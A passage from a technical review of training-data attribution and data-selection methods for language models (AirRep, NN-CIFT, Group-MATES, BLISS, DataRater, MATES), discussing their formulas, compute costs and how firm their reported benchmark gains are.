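Suppose three examples have dot products of 3, 0 and −1 with the query. Their weights are about 84%, 4% and 11%, so the subset scores 2.4, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. Because the weights use the absolute value of the dot product, a strongly harmful example also gets a large weight. If a subset contains only one example, that example's weight is 1 and the score is its dot product with the query, so the trained encoder can still rank individual examples.

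The loss compares pairs of subsets. For every query and every pair in which subset i truly helped more than subset j, the penalty is

−w log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). If the encoder puts the better subset ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31w. If it puts that subset behind by 1, the penalty is 1.31w. The weight w is the difference between the two labels, with a maximum of 5, and it is zero if the labels differ by less than 0.1. Fine-tuning is partly random, so a tiny difference could easily point the wrong way, and the cap prevents a few extreme runs from dominating.

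Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on datasets held out of its training. They used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses after retraining on random subsets. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small, before training | 384 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
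| LESS | 8,196 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 16.2 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 18.5 |
| AirRep | 384 | 21.1 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 46.1 | 26.2 |

AirRep averages 26.2 to LoGra's 18.5, and once trained it runs about 80 times as fast. Its higher average comes almost entirely from Alpaca and from SafeRLHF, a set of safe and unsafe answers. The two methods are nearly level on FLAN and on Tulu, another instruction collection. The test also favours AirRep, because its encoder was trained to make the same kind of prediction, while LoGra has no chance to adjust to the task. That advantage is fair if the goal is to predict the results of fine-tuning, but the result doesn't establish that AirRep would be better at tracing a single fact.

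Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Training the encoder with plain averaging raised the average LDS from 7.65 to 19.82, and attention pooling raised it further to 26.23. Adding attention to the untrained encoder or to LoGra made little difference. Most of the improvement over GTE-Small comes from the training, but with plain averaging AirRep would score only slightly higher than LoGra.

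The drawback is the 10,000 fine-tuning runs, although a much smaller training set was enough to outperform a version of LoGra with 1,152 numbers per example. Sun and colleagues estimate that the effort is worthwhile when scoring more than about 475,000 examples.

### NN-CIFT: a tiny network on ready-made embeddings

*Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data* (Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) introduces NN-CIFT, which trains only a small network on top of an existing, unchanged embedding model. The embedding model produces 1,024 numbers per text. The network takes the joined embeddings of a training example and a target example, passes these 2,048 numbers through a layer of 100 units, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It has 204,900 parameters.

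The network must run once for every pair of training example and target because it doesn't use a dot product. With 15,000 training examples and 5,000 targets, that means 75 million runs, which is manageable for such a small network. But the network could in principle learn that example A helps example B more than B helps A, whereas a dot product between embeddings from a single encoder gives the same score in both directions.

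To get training labels, Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür take 5% of the training examples and 5% of the targets and compute the original score for every example-target pair, which covers 0.25% of all pairs. They apply the method to four scores that they call influence functions, but only LESS uses gradients, as they also indicate in their slides. The times below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the MixInstruct dataset.

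| Score | How it values a training example | Uses gradients? | Original time (s) | With NN-CIFT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | Its gradient points the same way as the target's | Yes | 10,843 | 74 |
| DELIFT | Showing it in the prompt changes the model's answer to the target | No | 68,076 | 217 |
| DELIFT (SE) | Its text embedding is close to the target's | No | 218 | 48 |
| SelectIT | The model's uncertainty about it, with no target | No | 6,671 | 64 |

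DELIFT measures the effect of putting an example in the prompt, without training on it. DELIFT (SE) measures only text similarity, so the network learns to use one set of embeddings to approximate a score that a program could calculate directly from another set.

The reported savings range from 77% to 99%, but the figure for LESS looks too high. Every NN-CIFT time in the table is very close to 48 seconds plus 0.25% of the original time. The 0.25% is right for DELIFT, which runs the model on every pair. But LESS computes one gradient per example, so labelling 5% of the examples should take about 5% of the original time, or 540 seconds. That would bring the total to about 590 seconds, a saving of roughly 95%. None of these times include computing the embeddings, which Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür leave out because many teams already have them.

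The reported accuracy is harder to interpret. The mean squared error is 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 0.26. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür compare this only with random guesses and with predicting 0 every time. If most pairs have nearly the same influence, as they observe, predicting the average every time might do just as well. When they tried four embedding models, the errors on entirely new pairs were between 0.083 and 0.089, although the errors on the training pairs ranged from 0.026 to 0.077. They conclude that the choice of embedding hardly matters, but the same pattern would appear if none of the networks had learned much that carries over to new pairs. All these errors are for DELIFT labels, so they do not measure how well the network predicts gradients.

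The network's choices worked about as well as the originals. The Llama model was fine-tuned on 30% of the data and then tested on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It scored 76.7% when LESS selected the data, 76.5% when NN-CIFT imitated LESS, and 71.9% when the data was selected at random. With DELIFT (SE), which uses plain similarity, it scored 79.8%, higher than with LESS, the only gradient method. However, DELIFT (SE) also has a selection step that avoids redundant examples, and LESS does not.

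### Influence or only similarity?

Measuring text similarity takes little compute and no labels, so labeling data to train an encoder is wasted effort if the encoder only finds texts that resemble the query. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one similarity-based retrieval method as "similarity not causation". The method ranks training examples by how closely the model's representation of them matches its representation of the output, and its developers don't claim that it measures training influence.

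The method ranks training examples by how closely the model's own representation of each example matches its representation of the output. The method's developers make no claim about training influence.

Comparing the encoders with their untrained versions gives a first estimate of how much the training helps. Influcoder's training raised Recall@50 on facts from 0.279 to 0.460, closing about four-fifths of the gap to LESS. But the untrained version may be a weak baseline, since general-purpose encoders often measure similarity poorly until tuned for it. AirRep offers a better comparison because it starts from GTE-Small, which was already a similarity model. Training GTE-Small on retraining results more than tripled its average LDS.

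In another test that supports this, Sun and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked training example in SafeRLHF had the same safety label as the query. Training AirRep lowered this share from 90.6% to 87.2% but raised the LDS on the same dataset from 26.8 to 46.1. AirRep therefore became better at predicting the effects of training while becoming slightly worse at matching safety labels. On FLAN, however, training raised the share of top examples from the query's own task from 51% to 86%, so the encoder partly learned a more useful kind of similarity there.

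Off-the-shelf embeddings are a poor substitute for gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five datasets, and found negligible rank correlation between gradient methods and off-the-shelf embeddings. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Accuracy between gradients and embeddings was at most 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. An encoder that reproduces gradient rankings well must therefore have learned something that off-the-shelf embeddings lack.

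Influence and similarity still overlap at the top of the ranking. For 100 prompts, Anders and colleagues ranked 100,000 documents by EK-FAC influence and by BM25, which matches words. On average, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, against 0.1% by chance. When they used gradients without the Hessian, the overlap fell to 1%. Better influence estimates thus agreed more with similarity, so we should expect an encoder's choices to somewhat resemble the query, and this need not be a fault. They did not test embeddings.

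The labels may capture similarity in the form of the answer more than in content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data, and compared gradients across the resulting 35 datasets. After a correction for noise, the average cosine similarity was near 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same type of answer, and near 0 for the same benchmark with different types. The pattern held across eight models from four families.

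Influcoder is trained on cosines of this kind, so it could match many of its labels by recognising the format of an answer. That would still be influence in the strict sense, because training on single-letter answers lowers the loss on other single-letter answers. But it wouldn't help someone find where a model learned a fact. Format is a less likely explanation for Influcoder's results on facts, where the task was to find examples about one particular fact.

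Gradient labels can also miss the source of a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. In one of their two tasks, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the sources when each fact had one document. With 50 documents per fact, it recovered 45%, and most other gradient methods did much worse. BM25 did well throughout, because the invented names appear in both the query and the source.

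Yu, Wang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the usual loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of that loss contains a factor of 1 − p. A token predicted with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its weight, even if it is the word that states the fact. Removing this factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised one method's recall from 0.01 to 1.00 in a particularly hard setting. Labels corrected this way might also produce a better encoder, but they did not train one.

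The most direct test of an influence method is to remove the examples it selects and retrain. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports such a test for a gradient method. Removing the examples it selected raised the loss on the query more than removing those selected by BM25 or by GECKO, a text-embedding model, but the test covered only four queries. Kachler and colleagues did not retrain models without the examples Influcoder selected. AirRep's LDS results involve retraining, but on random subsets. The evidence that AirRep has learned influence is therefore stronger than the evidence for Influcoder, which has mainly been shown to imitate gradient scores.

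A team can use an encoder to draw up a shortlist, then compute gradients only for the examples on it. Anders and colleagues propose this method with BM25 producing the shortlist. In their data, however, a shortlist of BM25's top 1,000 documents would include only 28% of the 100 most influential. A trained encoder should miss fewer of them. In Kachler and colleagues' factual test, Influcoder placed 46% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 35% for BM25.

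## Predicting the influence of groups and of longer training

A one-step probe measures how a single page affects the target model after one training step, but a team uses the resulting scores to choose millions of pages for thousands of steps. This works only if the influences of separate pages add up and a page's effect after one step is a good predictor of its effect later in the run. Several newer methods are designed to avoid one or both of these assumptions.

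### Two near-copies of a page

Suppose 1.00 of the target model's reference loss comes from knowing little about forklifts, and each forklift page it trains on removes 10% of what remains of that. Page A and its near-copy A′ both get a label of 0.10, because the probe starts from the same checkpoint each time. Their labels add up to 0.20, but only 0.90 is left when the model trains on A′, so the pair lowers the loss by 0.19. Page B, on tax law, has a label of 0.095 and overlaps with neither. A team with room for two pages should take A and B, which lower the loss by 0.195, but choosing by label would give it A and A′.

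The error is small for two pages but grows with the size of the group. The labels of fifty near-copies would add up to 5.00, five times the most loss that forklift pages could remove, while the pages' true combined effect would be about 0.995. The check by Yu and colleagues used batches of 16 pages and a single step, so it provides little evidence about how the error grows.

A second-order approximation shows where the error comes from. Let Δ_A and Δ_B be the changes in the parameters that the two pages cause, and let H_ref be the Hessian of the reference loss. Then

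influence(A and B) ≈ influence(A) + influence(B) − Δ_Aᵀ H_ref Δ_B

The last term makes the two pages worth less together than the sum of their separate values if they push the parameters the same way along a direction in which the reference loss curves upwards, and more if they push in opposite ways. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds such a pairwise term to the influence function. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, the new estimates matched the effect of retraining without a whole group much better than plain sums did. The models were small, and none was a language model. A second experiment used the new estimates to choose data for instruction tuning, picking the best remaining example at each step.

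### After the first step

The second assumption is about how later training changes a page's effect. Suppose a step on page x moves the parameters slightly, and the model then trains on other pages. In plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the remaining displacement by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the training loss. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the displacement is left along a steep direction with ηH = 0.1, compared with 99.5% along a nearly flat direction with ηH = 0.0001.

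A one-step label counts both kinds of movement in full, so it overrates pages whose benefit other pages would soon overwrite or supply anyway. It can also underrate a page that prepares the model for later ones, such as an explanation of notation that becomes useful only when other pages use it.

### Group-MATES: relations between texts

*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* addresses the first assumption. Its method, Group-MATES, extends Yu and colleagues' MATES. It makes the labels by sampling stretches of the target model's training and recording influences along the way, so a label can reflect what the model has just learned from other texts. An early version used groups of two and labelled 80,000 pairs.

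The rater is a fine-tuned text-embedding model about the same size as BERT-base. It predicts each text's individual influence, then adjusts the prediction based on how similar the text's embedding is to those of other texts. Positive similarity lowers the predicted joint influence, and negative similarity raises it. As a simplified example, suppose the rater multiplies a text's influence by 1 minus half its similarity to a text already chosen, A. The influence of the forklift page A′, which has a similarity of 0.9 to A, would drop from 0.10 to 0.055. The tax page, which has a similarity of 0, would stay at 0.095 and be chosen second.

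The training is meant to make these similarities reflect shared effects on the model, which texts on the same subject do not always have. A text that solved an equation using a greatest common divisor and another that defined the term helped more together than their separate labels implied. Two opinion pieces about education, one stressing the role of parents and the other the role of teachers, partly cancelled each other's effects. The rater found cancellation fairly reliably but missed many of the strongest cases in which texts reinforced each other.

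A pool of 25.6 million texts contains about 330 trillion pairs, too many to compare. Group-MATES splits the pool into clusters and compares texts only within each one. With 10,000 clusters of equal size, about 33 billion pairs remain. It forms the clusters from the rater's embeddings, so texts with overlapping effects tend to be in the same cluster. Similarities between clusters were mostly close to zero, which suggests that ignoring them makes little difference.

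The published experiments with Group-MATES use DCLM, a benchmark that fixes the candidate data and training settings so that teams compete only on their choice of data. With models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, Group-MATES achieved an average score across 22 tests that was 3.5% to 9.4% higher, in relative terms, than random selection. This improvement was nearly twice that of the best methods that score texts one at a time. Group-MATES also needed up to 1.75 times fewer training tokens to reach a given score.

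Early experiments with the 400-million-parameter model show how much each part contributed. The benchmark is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

| Version | Average score | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.235 | 10.1% |
| Clusters from ordinary text embeddings | 0.233 | 8.9% |
| No extra labels for texts with extreme predictions | 0.232 | 8.7% |
| No relations between texts | 0.227 | 6.5% |
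| Random selection | 0.214 | – |

Relations between texts account for about a third of the gain. But nearly nine-tenths of the difference between the full method and the version without relations comes from five tests of symbolic problem solving, such as arithmetic. On the other 17 tests, the two versions scored almost the same. Either relations matter mostly for symbolic skills, or the full method did better on a few noisy tests by chance.

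A shorter experiment controlled better for chance by repeating the last 100 steps of training with five different splits of the data. The model trained on the relational rater's choices did about 6% better in relative terms than the model trained on an individual rater's choices. Choosing texts by measured group influence, without any rater, nearly doubled the gain, so a more accurate relational rater could achieve considerably more.

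### BLISS: training the score model through a proxy

Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, address the second assumption without making influence labels at all. They train a score model to give texts weights, and they judge the weights by how well a small proxy model does after training on the weighted texts. This is a two-level problem. The upper level is

choose θ_s to minimise L(validation; θ_p*)

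where θ_s denotes the parameters of the score model and θ_p* those of the trained proxy. The validation data are LAMBADA, which Yu and colleagues used as their reference set. The lower level defines the proxy:

θ_p* minimises Σᵢ Pᵢ L(xᵢ; θ_p) + γ KL(target, proxy) + λ‖θ_p‖²

The weight Pᵢ is a softmax over the scores. The second term penalises the proxy when its predictions differ from the target model's, and the third keeps the proxy's parameters small. Without the second term, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

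Solving the lower level completely for every change to the score model would take far too long, so BLISS alternates between short updates.

1. Score a batch of texts and turn the scores into weights.
2. Train the proxy on the weighted batch, for one step when the target model has 410 million parameters and for five when it has 1 billion.
3. Estimate how the proxy's validation loss would change if the weights changed.
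4. Adjust the score model to lower that loss, and return to step 1.

After 3,000 rounds of this, the score model rates the pool, and the target model trains on the top-rated 20% for 10,000 steps. The proxy then returns to its starting state, while the score model keeps what it has learned.

The third step uses the chain rule. It tells the score model to raise the score of xᵢ in proportion to

Pᵢ (∇L(xᵢ)·z − the weighted average of ∇L(xⱼ)·z over the batch), with z = H⁻¹∇L(validation)

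Here H is the Hessian of the proxy's training objective. The product ∇L(xᵢ)·z is the influence function with its sign reversed, so a positive value means the text is helpful. BLISS therefore trains the score model to give higher scores to texts with above-average influence on the proxy. This influence is supposed to differ from what the one-step probe measures because H⁻¹ accounts for how the proxy would settle after further training.

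Hao and colleagues approximate z with only three rounds of Hessian-vector products and a step size of 0.01. If the calculation starts from zero, this multiplies the validation gradient by about 0.030 in a direction with curvature 0.1 and by about 0.027 in a direction with curvature 10. The exact inverse would multiply it by 10 and 0.1, respectively. Three rounds would leave out almost all of the Hessian's correction, so the scores would depend on nearly the same gradient product as a one-step probe, computed on the proxy. Starting each calculation from the previous result would bring z closer to the exact answer.

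In the 1-billion-parameter setting, BLISS uses a score model and a proxy with 160 million parameters each. Selection took 1.86 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs with BLISS and 2.30 × 10¹⁹ with MATES, and most of that went to scoring the pool in both cases. The difference in time was larger, with BLISS taking 11.8 hours and MATES 30.3, because MATES has to probe texts one at a time on the target model. BLISS's peak memory use was higher, at 74.5 gigabytes against 63.5.

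### What the 1.7× speedup measures

Hao and colleagues report that BLISS reached the same performance as MATES 1.7 times faster with the 1-billion-parameter model. They plotted average accuracy on nine tests against training compute and steps, and selected new data for the target model every 10,000 steps. In a 50,000-step run, a speedup of 1.7 means that BLISS matched the final MATES score after roughly 29,000 steps.

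The final averages were 47.9% for BLISS, 47.5% for MATES and 46.4% for random selection. BLISS therefore gained only about 0.4 points in its last 21,000 steps. The curve is so flat that the standard error of about 0.45 points in each average could move the step at which BLISS reached MATES's final average by 20,000 steps or more, so the evidence is compatible with both no speedup and a larger one.

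Results also vary by chance between training runs. When Hao and colleagues compared BLISS and MATES using a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the two methods' models already differed by 0.7 points after the first round, in which both trained on random data. That is more than the final difference between the methods at 1 billion parameters.

BLISS's score model starts from random parameters, while the rater in MATES starts from pretrained BERT. This disadvantage makes BLISS's result more impressive. Matching MATES in less time without a pretrained model is useful, even if the speedup is uncertain.

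### Optimal control: labels from 100 steps

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, train a rater on labels as usual, but compute the labels over a longer stretch of training. Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a goal, such as a rocket towards an orbit. Here the system is the model in training, the controls are the weights of the texts, and the goal is a low total reference loss over all the steps.

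The method trains a proxy forwards for T steps and then works backwards through them, computing a target direction λ_t for each step:

λ_T = ∇L(reference; θ_T), and λ_t = ∇L(reference; θ_t) + (I − ηH_t) λ_{t+1}

A text's score is its gradient multiplied by λ_{t+1}, summed over all steps. A text scores highly if its gradient keeps pointing in the direction that will lower the reference loss over the rest of the stretch.

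Suppose there is one parameter and the reference gradient is always 2. If ηH = 0.1, the values of λ, working backwards, are 2, 3.8, 5.42 and so on towards 20. In a perfectly flat direction, they are 2, 4, 6 and so on, reaching about 200 after 100 steps. The flat direction gets ten times the weight because later training steps do not shrink changes along it.

Koh and Liang used the same kind of recursion to multiply a gradient by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. If the gradient and curvature did not change, a long enough training horizon would recover the influence function, up to a constant. Lengthening the horizon therefore gradually restores the Hessian that the one-step probe leaves out.

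Gu and colleagues ran 100 steps from each of five checkpoints of a 160-million-parameter proxy and averaged the scores for 160,000 texts. They then trained a 125-million-parameter rater, built much like Yu and colleagues' rater, to predict these scores. They used it to choose 50 billion tokens from 125 billion, adding some random noise to the scores to preserve variety. The reference set was LIMA, a collection of 1,030 instructions with high-quality responses.

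A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen data scored an average of 51.0% on nine tests, compared with 49.3% when the data was chosen at random and 49.0% when it was chosen by a rater trained on ordinary influence-function scores. Making the labels and running the rater took about a ninth of the compute needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The method runs once, before training begins, so the result can be used for several models, but the labels can't be adapted to the data that would most help each one.

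### DataRater: differentiating through the updates

In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) train a 50-million-parameter rater with meta-gradients, which are gradients taken through the training process itself. The rater weights the texts in each batch, and a 400-million-parameter language model takes two training steps on the weighted batches. Differentiating back through both steps shows how to change the rater to lower the language model's loss on held-out text. Eight language models train in parallel, and each restarts from time to time so that the rater learns from models at different stages of training.

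After one step of plain gradient descent, the derivative of the held-out loss with respect to a text's weight is −η∇L(held-out)·∇L(x), the gradient product that a one-step probe approximates. A second step adds a term with the Hessian, because the first step changes the gradients used in the second.

The held-out text comes from the same dataset as the training text, so no one has to choose a target skill. The rater learns which texts help a model learn that dataset quickly. Calian and colleagues tuned the share of texts to discard on a 50-million-parameter model. The best share was 75% for the Pile, a varied and lightly filtered dataset, 50% for an uncleaned version of the web dataset C4, and 10% for the cleaned version. On the first two, a 1-billion-parameter model needed up to 46.6% less compute to match a model trained on the full data, even counting the compute used to run the rater.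 On cleaned C4, the average improvement was small and scores on some tests got worse.

The lowest-rated texts in the Pile included wrongly decoded characters, scanning errors, long lists of numbers and English in capital letters. Simple rules would catch much of this, which is probably why so little was left to gain on cleaned C4. MATES and BLISS both select from C4, so the large savings on the Pile are weak evidence of how DataRater would compare with them.

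### Better targets, extra compute or different baselines

Extra compute does not explain most of these gains. Selection with Group-MATES took 12.2% of total compute for the 400-million-parameter model and 6.7% for the 1-billion-parameter model in the early experiments, and BLISS used slightly less compute than MATES. Gu and colleagues report that their 1.7-billion-parameter model learned twice as fast as one trained on randomly selected data. The speedup is still about 1.6 times when all the selection compute is counted toward a single model.

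DataRater doesn't save compute for a team that trains only one 1-billion-parameter model. Training the rater takes 58.4% as much compute as training that model, and the reported savings exclude this. In the best case, one filtered run plus the rater takes about 12% more compute than an unfiltered run. The rater saves compute overall once the team trains a second model of that size, or with a single larger model if the savings hold.

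The baselines are a bigger problem. Calian and colleagues compare their rater only with unfiltered data, so they cannot show that meta-gradients select better than a simple quality filter would. Gu and colleagues compare theirs with three other selection methods, but not with MATES. For the 410-million-parameter comparison, Hao and colleagues tested a released MATES checkpoint and copied the other baseline results from the MATES paper. Copying them is reasonable because the training setups match, but there is only one run per method and the advantage is 0.2 points.

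Changing only the training target gives a cleaner comparison. Gu and colleagues did this by shortening the stretch of training behind each label.

| Labels | Rater's correlation with its labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | – | 43.2% |
| Influence function | 0.32 | 43.0% |
| One step, early checkpoints | 0.54 | 44.6% |
| 100 steps, early checkpoints | 0.52 | 45.0% |
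| 100 steps, late checkpoints | 0.48 | 43.4% |

One-step labels provided 1.4 of the 1.8 points gained over random selection. Labels from a longer stretch of training added the other 0.4 points, which could be chance, and were slightly harder for the rater to learn. Labels from the influence function, which includes the Hessian, did no better than random selection, perhaps partly because the rater learned them poorly.

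Calian and colleagues also varied the horizon, differentiating through one, two, four and eight steps, and found that two did about as well as more. Eight steps is a tiny part of a training run, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer horizons.

The closest test for BLISS replaces the two-level problem with simultaneous updates of the score model and the proxy. This lowered average accuracy from 44.7% to 44.2% after 20,000 steps. The differences on some benchmarks were much larger, with the two-level version 3.9 points ahead on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and 3.7 points behind on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Hao and colleagues note that BoolQ strongly affects their averages.

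Overall, the case for modelling relations between texts is stronger than the case for predicting influence over longer training. Group-MATES is the only one of the four methods whose rater compares texts with each other. The others score each text separately, so two near-copies get nearly the same score. AirRep's pooling has a similar limit because it weights examples by their predicted effect on the query without comparing them directly.

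In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the choice of checkpoints mattered more than the length of the horizon. Labels from the first 50,000 steps led to 45.0% accuracy, while labels from the next 50,000 led to 43.4%, barely above random selection. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model searches widely early in training and later settles into a nearby solution, so early labels are better at steering it towards a good one.

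## Selecting data with predicted scores: total cost and results

Once a rater has scored the pool, the simplest way to choose training pages is top-k, which keeps the k highest-scoring pages. Yu and colleagues use a randomized version called Gumbel-top-k.

1. Divide each page's score by a temperature τ.
2. Add −log(−log u), where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each page.
3. Keep the k pages with the highest totals.

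The result is the same as drawing pages one at a time without replacement, with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes top-k, and at a very high τ it becomes random selection. The table shows three invented pages.

| Page | Score | Random term | Total at τ = 1 | Total at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −0.19 | 1.01 | 11.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 9.37 |
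| C | −0.3 | 2.25 | 1.95 | −0.75 |

A team that keeps two pages gets C and B at τ = 1, and A and B at τ = 0.1.

Top-k loses variety because similar pages get similar scores. If it selects one forklift page, it probably selects the page's fifty near-copies too. A random draw that gives each copy a 30% chance would select about 15 of them. Top-k also concentrates the rater's systematic errors. If the rater slightly overrates one style of writing, pages in that style are overrepresented at the top of the ranking.

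### What the random draw gives up

A random draw loses part of what the rater has learned, and at τ = 1 it may lose more than half. Suppose the labels have a standard deviation of 1 and the rater's correlation with them is 0.7. The predictions of a rater trained on squared error then have a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the random term's standard deviation is 1.28. When the team keeps a fifth of the pool, a page with an average prediction has a 17% chance of selection. The chance is 31% for a page whose prediction is one standard deviation above average, and 9% for a page one standard deviation below.

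Yu and colleagues tested three temperatures by training the 410-million-parameter model from step 40,000 to step 50,000. The second column of the table gives the average label of the chosen pages, calculated from the assumptions above. The other columns give measured accuracy on the nine tests, with zero and with two worked examples in the prompt.

| Temperature | Average label (calculated) | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, two examples |
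|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (top-k) | 1.0 | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 45.0% | 45.4% |

If the effects of pages added up, top-k should have scored clearly higher than the other methods. Yu and colleagues conclude that selection has to balance quality against diversity. The result fits that view, but when the tests are run without examples, about 60% of the advantage of τ = 1 over each alternative comes from BoolQ, one of the nine tests. Each average also has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The safer conclusion is that a team can select pages with a much lower average label without visible harm.

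They also varied the share of the pool they kept, from 0.5% to 50%. Every share beat random selection, though the smallest and largest did worst. The best share was smaller for the larger model, and they suggest keeping about 10% for it. Keeping a smaller share takes more compute, because the rater has to score more candidates for each page the model trains on. Scoring would take twice as much compute at 10% as at 20%.

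Variety seems to matter less when selecting data for a single task. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) used plain top-k to choose data for one task at a time and trained 125-million-parameter models on a fixed number of tokens. Performance on the chosen task improved as a smaller share of the pool was kept, even though training then repeated the same pages several times.

Separate scores for each query allow other selection rules. Sun and colleagues ranked each training example by its highest score for any test example and kept the top 1,000 for each task in FLAN. Models trained on AirRep's choices did about as well as models trained on all the data. Another rule cycles through the queries and selects the best remaining example for each. Both rules keep a query from being neglected when few examples help it. Neither works with an ordinary rater, which gives each page a single score.

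### The break-even pool size

A rater takes a fixed amount of compute to set up and a small amount for each page it scores. Let m be the number of labels, c_label the compute for one label, R the compute for training the rater, and c_score the compute for scoring one page. Scoring N pages with the rater takes

m·c_label + R + N·c_score

Scoring them directly takes N·c_direct, where c_direct is, for example, the compute for one gradient. The two are equal when

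N* = (m·c_label + R) / (c_direct − c_score)

Above N* the rater takes less compute. The same formula works with time in place of compute.

In Influcoder's factual test, setup took 462 seconds. Scoring then took 0.001 seconds per candidate, compared with 0.162 for gradient similarity, so the break-even pool size N* is 462/0.161, or about 2,900 candidates. The encoder's labels also came from 2,900 gradients. This match is expected, because if each label needs one gradient of the same kind that direct scoring would use, a rater can't break even until the pool is at least as large as the labelled sample. LESS took about three times as long per candidate as gradient similarity, so the rater breaks even against it at about 1,000 candidates.

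The next table compares larger experiments. The first three figures are reported ones, and the last comes from the formula.

| Rater | Direct method | Break-even pool |
|---|---|---|
| Influcoder | LESS on a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy | 7,100 |
| Influcoder | LoGra on the same proxy | 25,000 |
| AirRep, small training set | LoGra | 475,000 |
| BERT with 80,000 one-step probes | Full gradients of the 1-billion-parameter target | about 1.9 million |

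Most of the range comes from the labels, for which Influcoder needed only 4,500 gradients. The first two rows are conservative because Kachler and colleagues compared their encoder with methods running on a proxy that ranked the data less accurately than the encoder did. LoGra takes almost twice as long on the 4-billion-parameter target model, so the break-even point would be about 12,600 examples.

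AirRep and LoGra break even at 5.6 GPU-hours. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep can score more than 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. However, Sun and colleagues calculated these figures for a version of AirRep trained on about 100,000 examples, which only matches a weaker setting of LoGra. The version with the best results was trained on 100 times as many, so it probably breaks even only after scoring tens of millions of examples. A team that reuses the trained encoder can skip the setup.

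### Compute for a full pretraining run

Few pretraining teams would consider computing a gradient for every page, so random selection, which takes no compute, is a more useful comparison. Yu and colleagues give this breakdown of the compute for their two models, in units of 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

| Process | 410M model | Share | 1B model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.35 | 78.3% | 17.67 | 88.5% |
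| Making labels | 0.29 | 3.6% | 0.83 | 4.1% |
| Training the rater | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Running the rater on the pools | 1.46 | 18.0% | 1.46 | 7.3% |
| Total | 8.11 | 100% | 19.97 | 100% |

For the larger model, selection accounts for 11.5% of all compute, and nearly two-thirds of that goes to running the rater. Running the rater takes the same compute for both models because neither the rater nor the pools changed. Producing the labels takes nearly three times as much compute for the larger model, since every probe runs the target model. With a still larger target and the same data, the rater's share would continue to shrink, while labels would stay at almost 5% of the pretraining compute. A longer pretraining run with the same number of labels would reduce the labels' share too.

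Producing all 160,000 labels takes about 14 hours on the team's eight GPUs. This is about 15% of the training time but uses less than 5% of the training compute, probably because probing one page at a time leaves much of each GPU idle.

### How firm are the accuracy gains?

Yu and colleagues compared their method, MATES, with random selection and five other methods. All the models trained on about 25 billion tokens. Compute is again in units of 10¹⁹ FLOPs and includes the compute used to select data.

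| Method | How it chooses pages | 410M accuracy | Compute | 1B accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 44.5% | 6.35 | 46.4% | 17.67 |
| DSIR | Word patterns like Wikipedia's | 44.3% | 6.35 | 46.3% | 17.67 |
| LESS | Gradient direction | 44.6% | 246.35 | not run | – |
| DsDm | Influence estimated on a proxy | 44.9% | 10.72 | 46.7% | 22.04 |
| QuRating | Quality scores learned from GPT-3.5 | 45.2% | 26.35 | 46.9% | 37.67 |
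| SemDeDup | Removes pages with near-identical meaning | 45.2% | 7.81 | 47.1% | 19.13 |
| MATES | Trained influence rater | 45.8% | 8.11 | 47.5% | 19.97 |

MATES improved on random selection by 1.3 points with the smaller model and 1.1 with the larger one. The second figure is closer to 1.0 when calculated from the nine separate scores.

Each test has a limited number of questions, so each score has a standard error. For the smaller model trained on random data, the nine errors are 1.5, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 0.9, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.4 points. If they are independent, the standard error of the average is

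√(1.5² + 1.0² + … + 1.4²) / 9 = √16.06 / 9 ≈ 0.45

Yu and colleagues report an error of 1.3 or 1.4 for each average. This is the mean of the nine tests' errors, which would be correct only if the errors were perfectly correlated across tests.

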